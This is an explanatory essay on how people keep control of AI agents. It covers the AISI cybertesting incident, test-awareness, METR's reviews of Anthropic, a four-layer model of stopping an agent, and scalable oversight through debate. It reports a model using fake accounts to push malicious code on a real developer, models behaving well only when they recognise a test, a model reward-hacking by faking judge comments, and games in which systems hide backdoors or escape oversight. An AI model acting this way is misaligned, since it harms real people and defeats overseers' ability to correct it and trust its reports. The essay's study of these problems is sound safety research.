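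The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The reason matters because customers should see the improvement too if it comes from better training, but it may not carry over to ordinary use if the newer models merely recognised the test.

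Interpretability can help separate these explanations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers identified patterns of activity associated with this recognition, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Harmful behaviour became somewhat more common, so part of the model's good behaviour had probably depended on recognising the tests.

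Models can also make the opposite mistake. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Correcting the network settings would be enough if the models had no way to know the truth, but a model that ignores evidence also needs different training.

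### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators depend on what a developer shows them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July, in which it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

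METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, since it might no longer hold after the next large improvement in capabilities. It also depends on an accurate estimate of what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might be more capable of acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. But that version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

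Anthropic removed much more from a later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, so readers know that they cannot check part of the assessment themselves.

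Full access would not have removed all doubt either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.

### Knowledge in an organisation and knowledge at the controls

Somebody in an organisation may understand a fault while the person who can act on it does not. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, employees did not generally read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the incident. OpenAI also missed warnings in the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

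In a large organisation, people at different levels see different evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can overrule the tool for one patient, while its developer can see that its accuracy has been falling for weeks across thousands of patients. Unless the developer tells the radiologist, she will trust the tool more than she should and may not overrule it when it is wrong.

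People and AI systems can also weaken or drop an analysis's assumptions and doubts as they summarise it for the person who decides. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". An analyst might report that the payment agent matches 98 per cent of invoices correctly, provided that someone has checked the supplier file that week. An AI system shortens this to "98 per cent accurate in testing", and a manager's briefing describes the agent as reliable. Nobody has written anything plainly false, but the finance director then abolishes the weekly check to save money, removing the condition on which the figure depended.

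Hill's account is a theory, and he does not measure how often such losses occur. Companies can still use it to check whether the person who authorises a decision can find, understand and challenge the grounds for it. A document's length is not a reliable sign of this, because a long report can obscure the crucial condition that a one-page summary might preserve.

An on-call engineer cannot read a 186-page risk report before deciding whether to pause an agent. Someone has to turn the report's findings into instructions she can use, such as which alerts justify pausing the agent before anyone knows the cause, and which repairs should wait until the cause is known.

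## How the four layers depend on one another

Instructions for an on-call engineer help only if she has the right to follow them, can log in and can make the servers respond. A stop is like a chain, which holds only if every link does. Its chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

P(stop) = P(understanding) × P(authority, given understanding) × P(access, given both) × P(capacity, given all three)

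If each layer has a 0.9 chance of working, the product is about 0.66, so a company could still fail to stop its agent in about one emergency in three. A single weak layer lowers the chance further. If staff recognise only one fault in five, the chance of a stop cannot exceed 0.2, and with the other layers at 0.9 it is 0.15. A perfect login procedure would raise that only to 0.16, whereas training staff to recognise two faults in five would double it from 0.15 to 0.29.

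### When one cause breaks several layers

The formula is exact, but a company rarely knows the conditional probabilities it needs. It will more likely test each layer separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If each layer works in 90 per cent of real emergencies, the product is about 0.66, but the true chance that all four work can be anywhere from 0.6, when no two failures coincide, to 0.9, when all four always fail together. A shared cause can therefore raise the true chance above the product by concentrating the failures in fewer emergencies.

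A cause that is absent during the tests is more dangerous. Suppose the payment agent writes the logs that its overseers read. In a drill the logs are accurate and each layer scores 0.9. In a real emergency a bug or an omission by the agent may make the logs wrong, and the engineer may not notice. Even if she does, company rules may let her suspend payments only when the log confirms the alert. The log may also omit a bank token she needs to revoke, or show every copy as stopped when one is still running. If false logs cut the chance of understanding to 0.2 and the chance that each other layer works to 0.5, the chance of a stop falls from 0.66 to 0.025.

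Shared causes also weaken backups within a layer. A company might run two monitors so that one can catch what the other misses. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, describes how a common cause affects two such barriers. If q_cc is the probability that the common cause defeats both, and q1 and q2 are their separate chances of failure when it is absent, then:

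P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q1 × q2

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, together they miss 1 per cent. If half of each monitor's misses come from a false log that both read, the pair misses about 5.3 per cent, nearly all because of the log. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that, in the extreme case, ten safety techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

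Buying the monitors from different developers may not solve this. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that different AI models can fail together when they judge the same faulty evidence, such as shared measurements or a corrupted search index. The models' own errors can also overlap. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of this experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models. These programs also shared substantial failures, although mixing models helped.

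A better backup uses a different source of evidence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different physical quantities or use separate signal paths and power supplies. For the payment agent, the bank's record of transfers would be a separate source, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

### Acting before the harm is irreversible

Each layer also has to work in time. The condition for a successful stop is:

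time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time until the harm is irreversible

In the payment example, the faulty transfers begin at 2 a.m. and the bank releases them at 6 a.m., so the company has four hours to stop them. If an alert arrives after 10 minutes, someone makes a decision 5 minutes later, and it takes another 15 minutes to pause the agent and cancel the batch, the company stops the transfers within 30 minutes. If the decision has to wait for a director who wakes at 7 a.m., every layer eventually works, but the decision comes at least an hour after the bank releases the first payments.

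Some faults have no single deadline. Knight Capital's losses grew as long as its router kept trading, so a minute saved at any stage would have reduced them. When there is a deadline, a company can sometimes postpone it. For example, it could ask the bank to hold payments to new accounts for 24 hours, which would give a slow decision-maker time to respond.

Reviewers can also fall behind while working at their usual speed. If a company's agents produce 120 flagged actions an hour and its reviewer can clear 60, 240 flags will be waiting after four hours, and a new one will wait four hours for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that as agents are added, the number of actions and messages grows and the agents' interactions become harder to interpret. Chin and colleagues include slow reactions, and too many small disturbances at once, among the ways to lose control.

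### Formal and real authority

A director who is awake and answers the phone may still not really make the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a model of two people. The principal has formal authority, which is the right to decide. A subordinate, called the agent, investigates the options and recommends one.

The principal learns what each option is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite option whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his recommendation, because an option she picked blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, meaning effective control of the decision:

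P(subordinate has real authority) = (1 − E) × e

With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, this is 0.81. The principal makes an informed choice herself in 10 per cent of cases. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens. She could overrule him every time, but in most cases she has no basis for doing so.

Shared interests change how much this costs her. Let B be the principal's gain from her favourite option and α, a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of B that she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite. Before the cost of her own research, her expected gain is:

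E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

For the same values of E and e, the subordinate has real authority in 81 per cent of cases whether α is 0.9 or 0.2. If α is 0.9, their interests are close, so he mostly uses that authority as she would wish, and she can expect 0.83B. If α is 0.2, she can expect only 0.26B.

Shared interests also give the principal less reason to check. In the model, a small increase in her chance of being informed is worth (1 − αe)B per unit. When e is 0.9, this is 0.19B if α is 0.9 and 0.82B if α is 0.2. A principal who trusts her subordinate will therefore learn less and give him even more real authority. This is sensible if she has judged him correctly, but if she has overestimated α, she will check too little to discover her mistake.

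Overload has a similar effect. Suppose a manager who supervises one subordinate learns the options 50 per cent of the time, and the subordinate has real authority in 45 per cent of cases. If she takes on more subordinates and her chance of learning any one person's options falls to 10 per cent, each has real authority in 81 per cent of cases. A principal with little time also investigates only briefly and is more likely to approve whatever is proposed, so a tight deadline can shift a decision to the party with the information even when the principal answers in time.

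Formal authority can still be useful to an uninformed principal. Aghion and Tirole assume that she would rather accept the subordinate's preferred option than do nothing. They add that if some option would cause her a loss, she can withhold approval until he gives her verifiable evidence that his proposal is not that option. Similarly, the finance director could refuse to release any batch of payments until the bank has confirmed that each account number belongs to the named supplier. He would not have to understand the agent, but he would need evidence beyond the agent's own assurance.

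The model needs some changes to fit AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps its vocabulary but replaces the agent's own interests with misalignment and behavioural drift, because it doesn't assume that an AI agent has such interests. Tomašev and colleagues similarly write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. For an AI agent, α would measure how closely its trained behaviour matches what the overseer wants.

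An AI agent's information may also be wrong in ways that the model does not account for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that relies on a seller's web page, which its principal never sees and might have rejected as a source. If an overseer learns about the options only from the agent's reports, her chance of being informed depends on the agent, so she can no longer choose E.

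Aghion and Tirole's argument for tolerating overload is less convincing for AI. In their model, the best organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. An AI agent does not obviously need that encouragement, so a company that gives one employee 50 agents to oversee loses control and may not gain any initiative in return.

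### Observability and controllability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, separates the ability to act on a system from the ability to know its state. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out its internal state from its outputs.

Take a system with two internal quantities, x1 and x2, an input u that an operator chooses, and an output y that the operator can read:

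next x1 = 0.5 × x1 + u

next x2 = 1.1 × x2 + u

y = x1

In matrix notation, A = diag(0.5, 1.1), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0). The test for controllability puts B and AB side by side as columns, (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.1). The determinant is 1 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is not zero, so the system is controllable. The test for observability stacks C on top of CA, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Their determinant is zero, so the system is not observable, and the output never contains information about x2.

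If both quantities start at 1 and the operator does nothing, the output shrinks to about 0.001 after ten steps, so the system appears to have settled. Meanwhile, x2 grows by 10 per cent a step, reaching 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty.

An operator who knew x2 could correct it. When x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, inputs of about −2.02 and then about 1.01 bring both to zero. But if x2 is actually −1, the same inputs push x2 to −2.42, twice as far from zero as it would have been if the operator had done nothing. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the working code from seven servers.

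Another sensor would solve the problem without changing the input. If the output were x1 + x2, the determinant in the observability test would be 0.6, and the operator could work out both quantities from two successive readings. The hidden quantity would also matter less if it shrank by 10 per cent a step, because it would fade by itself. The most dangerous faults are those overseers cannot see and that grow when nobody intervenes.

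Observability corresponds roughly to understanding, and controllability to access and capacity together. Authority has no counterpart, because the equations give the same result whoever chooses the input u, with or without the right to do so. The example proves that complete power over a system does not bring knowledge of it, but it does not give a way to measure control over an AI agent. The tests require exact equations, which nobody has for a large model that acts on websites, banks and people. They also assume a fixed sensor, while an AI agent may be able to edit its own logs. And for most nonlinear systems, engineers cannot simply design the monitoring and the steering separately and then combine them.

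In control theory, a system is controllable if it can be brought to every possible state. People who oversee AI need less than this to stop a system, because they only have to bring it to one safe state.

### When one layer can stand in for another

A strong layer can reduce what the others have to do, even though a zero in any layer makes the product zero. If the payment agent's bank token allows at most 20 transfers a night of up to €10,000 each, the company cannot lose more than €200,000 through that token before morning, even if nobody notices the fault. Because the token limits what the agent can do, the engineer needs to understand less.

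*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares each right an agent receives to a dial. Widening the right means the principal reviews fewer actions but more actions go wrong, and narrowing it does the reverse. A company that sets a low cap on what an agent can spend without approval may therefore have to approve more payments by hand, and reviewers may stop reading them carefully.

Limits can also fail when agents delegate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a new agent's permissions generally be a subset of its parent's. This rule is not enough to enforce a limit on quantity. An agent that may make 20 transfers could create four helpers with the same allowance, and the five together could make 100. The bank would have to apply a single limit to their combined transfers.

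Other layers have substitutes too:

| Weak layer | Possible substitute | What the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Narrow permissions | Someone who knows which limits matter |
| Authority | Advance permission to pause in stated conditions | A reliable sign that the conditions apply |
| Access | Staff who can unplug the server | Someone in the building who knows which server it is |
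| Capacity to act | A bank that can hold the payments | A contract and somebody who answers at night |

Each substitute depends on another layer. The most useful are those that staff can prepare in advance, such as a transfer cap, because nobody then has to work them out under pressure. But a cap protects only against the harms its designer thought of. A cap on payments to strangers, for example, doesn't stop the agent from emailing them the supplier list.

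### Objections to the four-way split

Critics can fairly object that the layers are not really separate. In many companies, one entry in a permissions database both records who may give an order and lets that person give it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that authority has to hold in five domains at once, including people's informal influence, written procedures, machine permissions and real-world effects. Aghion and Tirole also find that authority and information affect each other, because information determines who really decides and people gather more of it when they have the right to use it.

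The split requires only that one layer can fail while another holds, which has happened in real cases. Anthropic had contractual authority over two uses of Claude but no access to the military's copy, and Knight's staff had authority and access but misread the fault. The layers are therefore distinct, but a change to one can affect another. A company that moves the right to suspend payments from the director to the engineer may also change how closely each of them watches the agent, so it should test the whole chain again.

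A more damaging objection is that four layers are too few, since they leave out motivation, for example. If an engineer with all four layers is willing to act only nine times in ten, the chance of a stop in the original example falls from 0.66 to 0.59. Reluctance can be deliberate policy. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who let minor bad decisions stand so that subordinates will trust them to intervene only in important matters. This is reasonable when everyone can tell which matters are important, but a serious fault can look minor in its first few minutes.

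The chain also leaves out coordination. If four people hold one layer each, a stop requires three handovers. If each handover is 95 per cent reliable, the chance of a successful stop falls from 0.66 to 0.56. People who share responsibility may also leave the checking to one another. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when several owners split the benefit of supervision, each has less reason to supervise, and total supervision can fall. An estimate of a real company's chances would therefore also need to account for willingness and handovers.

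The AI system's cooperation is harder to assign to one layer because it affects all four. A resistant agent could hide evidence, keep a spare credential or start another copy of itself. Work on corrigibility, including a formal model called the off-switch game, studies when an AI system would accept being stopped. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats alignment with the developer's intentions as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong safety measures might control a misaligned system.

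The second half of that claim supports leaving cooperation out of the chain, because people can sometimes stop a system that resists. The first half is too strong if control means being able to stop a system in time. The payment agent might pursue exactly what its developer intends and still pay strangers because of a faulty supplier file. A pause command also has no effect if it never reaches the agent's server, even if the agent would have obeyed it.

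### Whose control

Saying that "humans" control a system can leave unclear which humans do. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may have control of a situation when another has lost it. A company that buys an AI service shares control with the developer from the start. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this arrangement "stacked delegation", in which the company delegates judgement to a model whose limits the vendor has set. The company can change its prompts and procedures, but not the values trained into the model.

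Park used 20 two-option scenarios to test how firmly training sets those limits. After alignment training, a version of Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of this rigidity is desirable, because a model that drops every safeguard under pressure would be dangerous. But a manager who approves the model's advice may be endorsing a priority that the vendor chose and did not disclose.

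The definition of control partly answers this objection because it refers to "identifiable people". Anyone who claims that a system is under control should name those people and the orders they can give, so that a developer's control isn't mistaken for its customer's or the public's. But naming them does not show that the right people are in control. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could help a small elite gain de facto control of global political and economic decisions. Such an elite could have all four layers fully in place, so the objection still applies to any use of the layers to judge whether control is legitimate.

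### Control of every system without influence over the outcome

The four layers describe control over particular AI systems. Even if people controlled every system, they could still lose influence over what happens to them. Chin and colleagues mention AI-generated evidence flooding courts and AI-generated papers flooding research journals. A court could fully control its own AI tools and still be unable to do its work because of what other people's tools produce.

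Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Workers can strike, voters' taxes fund the state, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems take over most of this work, companies and governments will have less need to satisfy people.

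Competition would drive the change. Companies that keep close human oversight would lose business to those that hand more decisions to AI, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Each part of society could also weaken the others, for example if companies used their profits to lobby against limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

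Critics doubt that the process would go so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people would still own most capital after their labour lost its value, and could have AI systems invest it. Governments could also tax any income that went to AI systems. The post adds that the few people leading the dominant countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power, and that a gradual problem would leave time to respond. It concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite AI alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of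 power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

These replies weaken the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but they do much less to show that ordinary people would keep theirs. If a few owners and officials remain in charge, humans still have all four layers of control over every important system, but most people have lost their influence over the outcome, so the objection stands on either account.

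The early stages may be hard to recognise because people will still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI models for signs of disempowerment, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Each team would have a human member who could, at least formally, overrule the AI.

The four layers may still affect whether the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so delegation alone does not make it permanent. The ability to stop AI systems is one such means, if people can act together and bear the losses. A company that switches off its agents alone may lose its customers to rivals that keep theirs running. If a hundred companies each face that choice separately, they may all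 be unwilling to switch off their agents, even though they can.

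## What scalable oversight assumes about the four layers

Stopping an AI system starts with someone recognising that something is wrong, which is difficult when the system does work its overseers could not do themselves. Scalable oversight is meant for such systems, which may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*).

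People can supervise some tasks, such as labelling a picture, by demonstrating them. They cannot demonstrate a backflip for an oddly shaped robot, but they can tell a good one from a bad one. They may be unable to write or check a proof thousands of pages long. In the payment example, the engineer could compare account numbers with last month's. If her company asked a more capable agent to redesign its whole supply chain, the staff might not be able to tell a sound plan from one with a subtle and expensive flaw.

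### Debate step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose to train AI systems by having them argue against each other:

1. Two systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns to make short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
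5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems become more likely to argue in ways that win.

Suppose two systems debate before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters pick out the line of argument that decides the matter, so the judge has to settle only the last point and never sees a full comparison of the two places.

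The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system that defends a false answer will usually lose to one that exposes it, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

People do not have to judge every debate, because developers can train another model to predict human verdicts. After training, the system can also answer questions without debating them. Debate therefore mainly produces better feedback for training, and it does not monitor a running system unless somebody sets it up that way.

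### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support the method with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one system supplies solutions for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. A debate with a polynomial number of rounds extends this to PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

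In a debate, a weak judge can settle a large question, such as how many primes there are below about a million. The judge cannot count them but can test whether a single number is prime. One debater must state the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The debater then splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

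The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge gets the last step right. Real models and people meet neither condition, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as only analogies. A perfect strategy also helps little if training cannot find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

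### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

The first test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues then had an honest debater and a lying one take turns revealing pixels, and the judge sided with the honest one for 88.9 per cent of pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The liar could not misreport a pixel, and in these games it had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in the six-pixel game, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

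A dishonest debater has more freedom with language than with pixels. Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the system. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Judges did better still when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering the question alone. The second result was more worrying for debate because an overseer's disadvantage is often a lack of skill rather than a missing document.

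Consultancy matters because it resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Even if debate works well in a laboratory, most users will not have a second system to argue the other side.

### How success falls as the gap grows

These experiments compared a few judges and debaters at particular levels of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how an overseer's chance of success changes as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game and rated both players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses:

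P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

If the overseer and the system have equal scores at a game, the overseer wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9 per cent of the time. A lead in general ability may produce a larger or smaller lead at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games and measured how skill at each one rose with general ability.

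The paper uses its results to calculate the chance that nested oversight succeeds. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, as it is for the four layers.

| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
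|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept a false answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection as the one killer among villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate does best partly because more capable judges were better at deciding debates, while more capable debaters were no better at winning them. But a judge who picks a side at random will be right about half the time, so debate's 51.7 per cent success rate is poor for a safety measure. That figure also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

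The games are simplified, and the researchers measured general ability with scores from a public website where people compare chatbots, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real company. But the differences between games show that the chance of catching a harmful program may be very different from the chance of catching a false answer. A developer therefore cannot test oversight on one task and assume it works on the rest.

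### The strongest results of 2026

Most earlier studies tested debate on models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

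Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was doing this about 90 per cent of the time. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
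|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the weaker judge and a perfect one. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

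The result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a separate test, the model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The system could learn the right answer without being able to convey it to the judge, much as Knight Capital's computers sent warnings that nobody used.

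In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments across five experiments. About half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but there was no real change after a consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

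Debate therefore helped people in a setting where the debaters had no hidden text. But the judges started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so about half of the improvement could have come from dropping a false belief without learning the true one. A group vote weighted by confidence did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion added nothing to what members had gained from reading the debate.

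AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where a weaker AI judge was enough. One difference is that Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters. In the mathematics experiment, the critic improved along with the solver and protected the judge from tricks that would otherwise have developed during training.

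*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers another explanation. In tests on code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairs of models met both conditions. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

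Weaker judges may also do better when the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the systems settled their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' score by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered the scores of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The method would be risky if the systems might agree on a falsehood.

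The 2026 results are good evidence that debate can improve a judge's verdicts and keep training on course. They come mostly from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure success, but scalable oversight is most necessary where nobody has the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may not work beyond that level.

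### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even with a careful judge and an honest opponent. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where it was.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent could always point to the false half because the theorem assumed it had unlimited computing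 power, which a real opponent lacks.

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error. Otherwise, every step the judge checks is correct, as in an honest argument. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

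Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. For example, an expert may be right because of long experience but unable to explain every step to a layperson.

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against a far more powerful liar. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

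### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim further. The prover earns a reward if it is right about the direction of the error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Human judgement settles only the last subclaim.

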